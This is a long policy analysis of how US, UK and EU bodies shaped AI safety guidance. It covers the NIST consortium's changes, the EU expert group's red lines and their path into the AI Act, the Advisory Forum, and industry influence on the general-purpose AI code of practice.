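Between those two dates, on 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, and promised that existing standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research.

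Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the Harvard Kennedy School website, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

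MacKenzie was largely right about testing for the most serious dangers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick's plan for the centre still covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao's reading has held up better on everything else. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for the centre: the adoption of AI in the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

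The consortium seems to have done little in this period. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration proposed using the consortium to establish a measurement science that would promote AI's development. Ten months later, on 29 May 2026, NIST announced that the body was now the NIST AI Consortium and would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated at the end of July, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

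The work now belongs to six task groups:

- drafting preliminary standards for testing AI, called "zero drafts", to hand to private standards bodies
- building tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA
- finding gaps in the science of evaluation
- reducing misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models, together with the intelligence agencies' research arm
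- writing templates for documenting data, models and tests
- sharing methods of evaluation for chemical and biological security, a group NIST brought back from the old consortium

Risk and dangerous capabilities are still on the agenda. The fourth group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, has bias in its name, but its purpose is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models. No group is assigned to find out whether AI treats people unfairly when they apply for a job or a home, and none has taken over the work on authenticating digital content.

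Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST (2026) used softer wording in the official notice, writing that members "may be asked" to sign. Under the amended agreement, members may describe the consortium publicly only in one prescribed paragraph. NIST tells them to make no further statements about it, offers a procedure for clearing opinion articles in advance, and warns of "appropriate action" against those who go beyond the paragraph. A civil rights group that joined to object to the new direction would apparently have to do so in private.

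By 20 October 2026, NIST's list of consortium members was shorter than at launch and well below its peak of more than 280 members. The table leaves out repeated entries and counts think tanks, professional societies and non-profit health providers as non-profits.

| Members | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 97 |
| Trade and industry bodies | 14 | 14 |
| Universities and their centres | 38 | 41 |
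| Non-profits | 52 | 33 |
| Government bodies | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 224 | 187 |

The AFL-CIO's institute, UnidosUS and the privacy group EPIC, which published the rival to the Senate's roadmap, are no longer on the list. The defence contractors Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and an arm of General Dynamics have been added since the first list.

A few critics may have walked out, but Bank of America and Wells Fargo are also missing from the second list. Cisco bought one member, Robust Intelligence, in 2024, and others may not have finished the paperwork. CDT, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI remain, and Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum appear only on the second list.

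Companies made up 52 per cent of members at both dates, so a change in the balance of members can't explain the new agenda. NIST chose the tasks in 2023 to fit one president's order and in 2026 to fit another's plan, and it tells applicants that activities may change with "U.S. Government priorities". The members had joined a research project whose subject they did not control. If the consortium had published its own findings on fairness or safety, the new administration would at least have had to disown them openly.

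Britain's counterpart went through a similar but smaller change. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after a change of government, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The British institute has never had a mass-membership body. It grew out of a 2023 government taskforce whose advisory board included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and senior security officials. It has also provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and for which about 30 countries nominated advisers. The report is public and names its experts, so outsiders know much more about that advice than about the US consortium's advice to NIST.

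### How voluntary guidance gained force

NIST can't punish anyone, so its guidance has gained force mostly through other people's decisions. State legislators were the first to give it legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, gave companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation themselves and followed the latest version of NIST's risk framework or something equivalent. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defence to companies that follow NIST's supplement on generative AI, though they don't have to follow it. Following a harmonised standard in the EU brings a similar but stronger legal advantage.

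Both states referred to the most recent version of the text, so it matters who controls the next version. Michigan Public (2025) reported in July that the White House planned to revise the federal guidelines on AI safety and remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from the risk framework. If NIST did that, it would change what counts as good practice in states whose legislators never voted on the revision. The people who commented between 2021 and 2023 would have helped write a text that a later administration could alter on its own.

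The second route is government purchasing. On the same day, the president signed an order that barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display what the order defines as partisan bias. CAISI has also agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations of AI that federal bodies buy through a shared platform called USAi. A test method that began as a voluntary draft could become close to a requirement for companies that want to sell to the government.

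Courts and regulators could also use NIST's drafts to judge companies. When NIST published a draft in late 2025 on applying its cybersecurity framework to AI, the law firm Crowell (2026) told clients that it could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A plaintiff trying to show that a company was careless can point to a government document listing sensible precautions. For the same reason, AI 800-1 might carry some weight even as an abandoned draft, although a defence lawyer would point out that NIST never finished it.

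The government can produce such guidance without consulting the public. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) the following month. Anyone with an email address could comment on the first draft of AI 800-1, and more than 70 experts did. Only people who have seen the new framework can tell which of those experts' points, if any, it includes.

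## The EU's High-Level Expert Group and the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, and in April 2019 the group published seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". The requirements were voluntary, like NIST's risk framework, but the Commission can propose laws, and in 2021 it included most of them in its proposal for the AI Act. Some members had also wanted the group to name uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group dropped that idea, but the EU has since banned some of those uses.

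### Fifty-two experts

The European Commission had planned a smaller group, and its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 people or organisations. About 500 applied, according to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions and won a seat. Applicants needed experience in AI or a related field, and the Commission's list of fields included business, law, consumer protection, psychology and the arts. A consumer group could therefore qualify more easily than under the Bank of England's rules, which favoured organisations that used AI at scale.

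Members worked unpaid, though the Commission reimbursed their travel costs. They were to adopt texts by consensus. If they had to vote, those who lost or abstained could attach their reasons. The Commission did not commit to act on anything they wrote.

Two counts of the group's membership are available, one from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, and one from Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner.

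| Members' background | Metzinger (2019) | Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | 23 |
| Academia | 19 | 17 |
| Civil society | 10 | 6 |
| Public bodies | No separate count | 4 |
| Total | 52 | 50 |

Some members left while the group was active, which explains part of the difference. Metzinger's ten civil society seats probably also included public bodies, and perhaps trade associations. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry members, half the group, by adding lobbying associations to the 23 companies. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to the trade association Digitaleurope, which also had a seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

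Breton defended the number of companies by saying that the group had two jobs, writing ethics guidelines and making recommendations on policy and investment, and needed firms of different sizes from different sectors. That is a fair reason for having many companies advise on investment, but a weaker one for having them negotiate the ethics text, since the Commission could have appointed two groups.

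Only members who sat in a personal capacity had to declare their interests. Breton wrote that the Commission had scrutinised those declarations, but outsiders can't check this. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the declarations, saying they contained personal data. The same article notes that Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat, also receives money from technology companies.

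### The guidelines and the AI Alliance

The Commission set up the European AI Alliance alongside the expert group, as an online platform that anyone could join. The experts were to steer its discussions and reflect its members' views in their own work. Under the Commission's original timetable, the experts would have drafted the guidelines by summer 2018 and spent the autumn consulting the Alliance. But they first met only on 27 June, according to Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018), and the public draft came out on 18 December.

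People outside the group had until 1 February 2019 to respond to the draft guidelines, and sent more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Metzinger's slides show that the experts planned to summarise the main comments with their replies and to deliver the final text on 20 March. That schedule gave them less than seven weeks after the deadline, which left little time to reconsider anything fundamental.

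The draft and the final version differ all the same. The experts had started with ten requirements. They merged eight of them into four pairs (robustness with safety, for example), kept transparency and accountability, and added one on society and the environment. The result, published on 8 April, was seven:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about a system and can step in.
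2. Technical robustness and safety: it works reliably, resists attack and has a fallback.
3. Privacy and data governance: it protects personal data, and its developers check the quality of what they train it on.
4. Transparency: others can trace and explain its decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: its developers look for bias, make it accessible and consult those it affects.
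6. Societal and environmental wellbeing: its developers consider energy use and effects on work and democracy.
7. Accountability: someone can audit it, and people it harms can get redress.

The comments may well have prompted the new sixth requirement, but 500 submissions are too many for anyone to credit it to a particular group.

In June 2019 the experts sent the Commission 33 recommendations on policy and investment. They warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules but advised the EU to regulate AI more strictly where the risk is greater. In July 2020, after several hundred organisations had tried an early version, they published an assessment list that turns the seven requirements into questions for developers. One question is whether a system has a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation.

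### The dispute over red lines

Early on, the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report that the two ran several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring (rating people's general conduct, as in China), automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

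Metzinger told them that many industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of Digitaleurope, was the member who made sure this happened. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The published drafts are consistent with this account but do not prove it. The December 2018 draft listed the red lines as "critical concerns", and according to Faegre Drinker (2019) the experts acknowledged that they had not agreed on them and asked the public for views. The draft was already mild on citizen scoring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019) summarised it as saying that anyone scoring people in a limited social domain should give them a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out. So the firm version was gone before outsiders could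 comment on it.

The consensus rule helps explain why the group settled on "concerns" instead of bans. A ban required every member to accept the same boundary, while members could agree to a "concern" and still disagree about where the boundary lay. Enough determined objectors could therefore block a ban without an industry majority.

The disagreement did not simply divide companies from ethicists. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped write the red lines. Two academics were among the strongest opponents of a draft passage on long-term risks, such as systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the passage stayed. The specific scenarios appear in a footnote to the final version, with a note that many members thought them unrealistic.

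The experts did write that some rights, such as human dignity, can't be traded off, and that a developer who finds no ethically acceptable compromise should not go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger acknowledges in his slides that such situations can arise. But a company decides for itself whether it is in one, whereas a ban on citizen scoring would have applied whatever the company thought.

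### Was it "ethics washing"?

The phrase "ethics washing" was already in circulation, and Wagner had written about it in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger's slides define it as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In an op-ed the day the guidelines came out, Metzinger called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also called them the best in the world on the subject, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. The mathematician Häggström (2019) agreed about the whitewashing in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final version, so their criticisms are not independent.

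Other members agreed with some of this criticism. Pachl thought industry dominated the group too much, and described voluntary guidelines as far too little when the real question was legislation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now later said that the organisation had criticised the industry dominance from inside the group and pushed for regulation and red lines. Metzinger also thought the guidelines glossed over the problem of explaining AI decisions, but Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Vienna University of Technology, thought the work had shown how much research the problem still needed.

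Metzinger's definition can be tested against what happened to regulation, and there is some evidence of delay. The group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 for fear of missing the deadline for the guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta observe that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. But the pause lasted only months. The group's recommendations came out in June 2019, and the next month Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking the Commission presidency, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office.

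The EU passed a law despite any hope the companies had that guidelines would replace one. The charge better fits how the Commission treated its experts. In February 2020, before the group had finished its work, the Commission published a White Paper, a document setting out options for legislation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that members had to read about the White Paper in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been a fig leaf. The Commission had also passed over the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics.

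### How the requirements became duties

The group's work reached the law through the Commission. In the White Paper, the Commission listed possible binding requirements for high-risk AI, including good training data, record-keeping, robustness and human oversight. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, and in the accompanying memorandum it described the requirements for high-risk systems as derived from the group's guidelines.

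That is much stronger evidence of influence than there is for the Bank of England's first forum, which the PRA mentioned in a single footnote. But it is the Commission's own account, and the Commission had a reason to show that it had consulted widely. In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) finds that the expert group notably influenced the Act, but that lawmakers also built on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and on product safety rules.

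The table sets the seven requirements beside the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| The group's requirement | What the AI Act makes compulsory | What it leaves out or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers must design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them (Article 14) | Little on agency outside the banned practices |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Little |
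| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality and origin of data (Article 10) | Privacy, which the GDPR covers |
| Transparency | Documentation, automatic logs and instructions for the organisations that use the system (Articles 11 to 13) | Explanations for affected people, which Article 86 covers only for certain decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of data for bias (Article 10) and accessibility for disabled people (Article 16) | A general duty to be fair |
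| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Nothing specific | Almost everything, which Article 95 leaves to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Quality management, an assessment before sale, and fines | A right to compensation |

The AI Act turned the expert group's requirements that an engineer or auditor can check into legal duties, but left the broader social aims mostly voluntary. It gave the least binding force to the environmental aim, which the experts had added between their draft and final versions.

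The assessment list and the AI Act closely resemble each other on one point. The list includes a question about a stop button, and Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The experts may well be the source of this requirement, but EU machinery rules have required emergency stops for decades, and officials used to product safety law could have added the button on their own.

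In 2019 a bank that used AI to decide who got a loan could read the guidelines, decide that its model was fair enough and take no further action. From December 2027 the Act will require the bank's supplier to examine the training data for bias, document the model, build in logs and let staff overrule it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). How thorough the bias check has to be will depend heavily on standards that a European committee is still writing.

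In June 2023 Parliament voted for an article that would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, all taken from the group's list. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the article in their final negotiations. Recital 27 of the final Act still names the group's seven principles, but it calls them non-binding and encourages people to use them when they write standards and codes. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but nobody can be fined for ignoring one.

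Parliament also secured a requirement to assess AI systems' effects on fundamental rights, which the experts' guidelines had recommended doing before developing a system. The Commission had left this out of its proposal, and more than a hundred civil society groups campaigned for it in 2021. Article 27 now requires such an assessment from public bodies and some companies, including banks that score customers' credit. Parliament wanted these organisations to involve representatives of the people affected, as far as possible, but in the final text this is only a suggestion in a recital.

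### From red lines to bans

In its June 2019 recommendations, two months after the guidelines, the group returned to the idea of ruling out certain uses. It asked the EU to ban mass scoring of individuals and opposed unjustified biometric tracking, including facial recognition and the reading of emotions. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting these recommendations. It is not clear why the group could agree on a ban in June but not in April. One possible reason is that the recommendations would bind nobody until legislators acted on them, while companies expected customers to hold them to the guidelines immediately.

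| Early red line or concern | Commission proposal, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for companies too, where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identifying people by their faces | Police may not do it live in public places, with exceptions | Much the same, with tighter conditions |
| AI that hides what it is | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI | The same duty, with a few exceptions |
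| Autonomous weapons | Outside the law's scope | Outside the law's scope |
| Long-term risks | Nothing specific | Duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models |

The ban on social scoring is the clearest example of an idea that carried over from the expert group to the AI Act. The Commission's proposal applied the ban only to public authorities, and the Council and Parliament extended it to private companies.

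Different groups pushed for restrictions on facial recognition. Campaigners, led by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), had been calling for bans on some uses of AI since before the Commission published its proposal, and the EU's data protection authorities wanted a general ban on recognising people in public places. Parliament voted for a complete ban on live recognition. The member states insisted on exceptions, so police may still use it to look for missing persons, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, usually with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

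Four of the bans in the 2024 Act were not in the Commission's proposal. They cover scraping facial images from the internet to build databases, inferring emotions at work or school, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as religion, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Parliament added these, in each case after pressure from civil society, and had to accept exceptions to most of them. The expert group had raised the issue of inferring emotions in 2019, but nothing suggests that this led legislators to ban it.

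The Commission's proposal for the AI Act excluded military AI from the start because national security is a matter for the member states under the EU treaties. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had suspected the arms industry's influence instead. The treaties do not explain why the White Paper also left out AI weapons, even though Parliament had called for a ban on them in 2018 by 566 votes to 47.

The group's treatment of long-term risks has held up least well. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added them later, mostly in response to systems like ChatGPT, and a separate code now fills in the detail. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. These developments don't make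 machines conscious, and Metzinger had conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely. But the group was appointed to advise on "mid to long-term challenges" and confined loss of control to a footnote, while the law included it five years later.

### The Advisory Forum

The Commission chose to create the expert group, which ended when its mandate ran out in 2020. Its closest successor, the Advisory Forum, has a firmer legal basis because Article 67 of the Act requires the Commission to have one. The article also requires the Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small and large firms. Members serve two-year terms and can renew once.

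Besides the Fundamental Rights Agency, the permanent members of the Advisory Forum are the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the three European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares requests for standards. The standards bodies therefore sit on the forum that comments on the requests they will receive. They know what can be done by a deadline, but they also have an interest in how demanding the requests are.

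The Commission appointed the other members on 1 June 2026. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 of the 174, about a fifth, as representing registered non-profits. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that has a seat itself, thinks this falls short of the balance the Act requires. The figure alone doesn't show whether it does, because universities and researchers also count as non-commercial. Civil society had a smaller share of the expert group, with six of 50 seats by Breton's count.

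The delay in appointing the Advisory Forum's members did more obvious harm. In the nine months between the close of applications and the announcement of the members, the Commission worked on guidelines for high-risk systems and the EU negotiated the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, EDRi complained that the amendment was discussed in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry. Parliament and the Council had created the forum to give balanced advice, but it could not advise on the largest change to the Act so far.

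The Forum has met twice, in June and on 16 November 2026, the legal minimum for a year. At the second meeting, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. Members then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, two subjects on which the AI Office may want advice.

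The Forum does not appear to have published an opinion by early December 2026, and its first annual report is still to come. Under Article 67, it writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, requests them, and neither has to respond. The Forum could contribute early to the official template for the fundamental rights assessments that Parliament put into the Act. The AI Office drafted the template with help from the Fundamental Rights Agency and, as Uuk reports, is taking comments from anyone until 15 January 2027. Forum members can comment individually, but the Forum would need a request to issue a joint opinion.

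## Drafting the EU code for general-purpose AI

The High-Level Expert Group wrote principles, and the Commission later put some of them into law. For general-purpose AI models, the law came first. A few broad articles of the AI Act set out the duties of the companies that make such models. Between September 2024 and July 2025, 13 independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to meet those duties, while about a thousand people followed the drafts and many commented on them. None of the British, Singaporean or American forums gave outsiders this much control over a text with legal consequences.

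The companies covered by the code had better access to the 13 experts than anyone else. Several important changes between drafts favored them, including one that Google and Microsoft had requested in identical words. But the final text is firmer on copyright and fundamental rights than the last public draft, contrary to the companies' wishes.

### How Article 56 works

The idea of a code came from governments that wanted lighter rules. Neither Parliament nor the Council proposed codes of practice when they added duties for general-purpose models to their versions of the Act. In a paper circulated in November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Codes then appeared in the closed negotiations on the final Act, alongside binding duties.

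Every provider has to document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Only a few models had passed that threshold when the drafting began.

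EU product laws usually leave the details of compliance to harmonised standards, but those take years to write, and the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the standards. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models when the code came out.

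Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office organises the drafting. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 but did not specify who would write the text. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge whether the code covered the duties adequately. If no adequate code existed by August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules, so even companies that disliked the code had a reason to keep taking part.

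The AI Office ran the process in six steps.

1. On 30 July 2024 it called for participants and opened a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions.
2. On 30 September nearly 1,000 people joined an online plenary. They worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, on assessing systemic risks, on technical measures against those risks, and on how companies govern them.
3. On 14 November the experts published a first draft of 36 pages. Participants had two weeks to respond and sent 354 written comments.
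4. On 19 December a second draft followed, with 66 pages and much more specific commitments. Comments closed on 15 January 2025.
5. The third draft came out on 11 March, about three weeks late, and participants commented until the end of the month.
6. On 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline, the experts delivered the final text in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

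In each round the experts also met member states' representatives, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and, separately, the model providers.

### Thirteen experts with the pen

The AI Office chose the working groups' 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who were unpaid. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montreal. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures.

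Unlike the High-Level Expert Group, the chairs did not need consensus. They could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did.

The AI Office limited the participants' control over the code. It framed the questions in the first consultation and gave legal advice throughout. Under the Act, the code was supposed to cover how detailed the public summary of training data should be, but the AI Office wrote its own template for the summary. It showed participants its preliminary ideas and took comments on them until 31 January 2025. Participants therefore had less influence over the template than over the code, although every provider has to use the template, whether or not it signs the code.

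Outsiders will find it hard to work out why the chairs made particular choices. The chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. NIST posted the comments on its risk framework online, but the AI Office does not appear to have posted those on the code. When a researcher asked for these and other records in December 2025, the Commission first proposed limiting the request to 15 documents.

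### Separate workshops for model providers

*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put industry at 21 per cent of participants at the first plenary and model providers at 4 per cent. Academics and other individual experts made up more than two-thirds. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

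The model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the timetable on the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed a fourth round for late March 2025. CSIS predicted in November 2024 that the frank exchanges would happen in these workshops and that the other meetings might matter less.

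*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes the other meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react with emojis. Sometimes they had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

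Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigation's publishers campaign against corporate lobbying. Several of its sources were anonymous, and most of the named ones had been disappointed by the process. It came out before the final text, so it covers only the first three drafts. Its documentary evidence, such as confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states, is stronger than the complaints about meetings. But the Commission confirms the central fact, that model providers had meetings nobody else could attend.

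The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is very hard to reconcile with the Commission's page, which invites providers to dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

There was a better argument for treating model providers differently. Only they have duties under these articles, and only they can sign the code. They also know the most about what a test can detect or what a safeguard costs, and Article 56 itself gives them a larger role than other groups. Chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include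 civil society at all.

These arguments justify holding separate workshops, but not keeping what was said there from the other participants. The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share the workshop minutes with all plenary participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, participants did not receive them. If so, a consumer group could not answer an argument a company had made in a workshop, because it did not know about the argument.

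The campaigners also objected to the contractors. The AI Office had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Wavestone won a partner award from Microsoft at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Accenture, which sells services with several model developers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple were paying corporate members of CEPS.

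Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising was the most sensitive of these tasks, because a summary can play down an argument without anyone noticing. However, nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary, and the Commission reported that the chairs received the written submissions on the first draft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought the ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but might be a political problem. Wavestone declined to explain its tasks, citing its customers' privacy.

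In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission's own tender rules required it to reject contractors with a commercial interest in the outcome. The Ombudsman had warned about similar contracts in a 2020 case. The groups said the Commission had not responded to their original criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

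### What changed between the drafts

The drafts are better evidence of who shaped the code than unequal access, which does not prove unequal results. The table follows seven points from an earlier version to the final one. A safety framework is a company's written plan for assessing and limiting systemic risks.

| Point | Earlier draft | Final text, July 2025 | Who gained from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
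| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: on the list of risks that providers must assess | Off the list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others | Companies, though less than in the third draft |
| Outside evaluation before release | Second draft: only in a few remaining cases | Required, with two exceptions | Safety groups |
| Review of the safety framework | Second draft: every six months | Every 12 months | Companies |
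| Data sets obtained from others | Second draft: copyright due diligence | No specific measure | Companies |
| Output that infringes copyright | Third draft: reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of use | Rightsholders |
| Documentation of training data | First draft: little beyond the Act | Much more detail, which the AI Office can request | Authorities and rightsholders |
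| Publishing safety documents | First draft: strong encouragement to publish | A summary, where it is needed to limit systemic risks | Companies |

The treatment of discrimination is the clearest case of a change that companies had asked for. The experts' second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to assess, separate from the "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then argued, in the same words, for moving it to the additional risks, and the experts did so in the third draft.

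A comparison of texts can establish little more than that the request came first and the match is exact. The companies' argument may have persuaded the experts on its merits. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler system can discriminate when it sorts job applications. The AI Office had also suggested, in a note in the second draft, that such questions might belong in its own guidelines. The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but it can't show whether their argument or their influence on the process decided the matter.

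The companies lost part of that gain in the final code. Eight current and former MEPs told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, of their "great concern" about the third draft, and civil society groups wrote to her as well. Under the final code, a provider must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other types of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, said MEPs had secured the provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Benifei had an interest in claiming the credit, but the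 text did change in the direction the MEPs wanted.

The companies also disagreed about outside evaluation. In the first draft, the experts wanted independent evaluators involved both before and after a model's release. Several industry representatives called compulsory outside assessment burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the Act. Groups worried about catastrophic risks wanted it to be mandatory, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. In their second draft, the experts sided mostly with the objectors. They limited outside assessment before release to residual cases and said it was not a form of advance approval.

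The final version is stricter. A company must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The first exception could exempt many models, because the company itself makes the comparison. Still, the code includes a general duty of this kind, which industry had opposed.

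The companies pushed harder on copyright than on anything else. A participant from an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Early drafts committed companies to copyright checks on data sets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that they would have to prove their own compliance, which reversed the usual burden of proof. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about such data, and the final text has no specific measure on such data.

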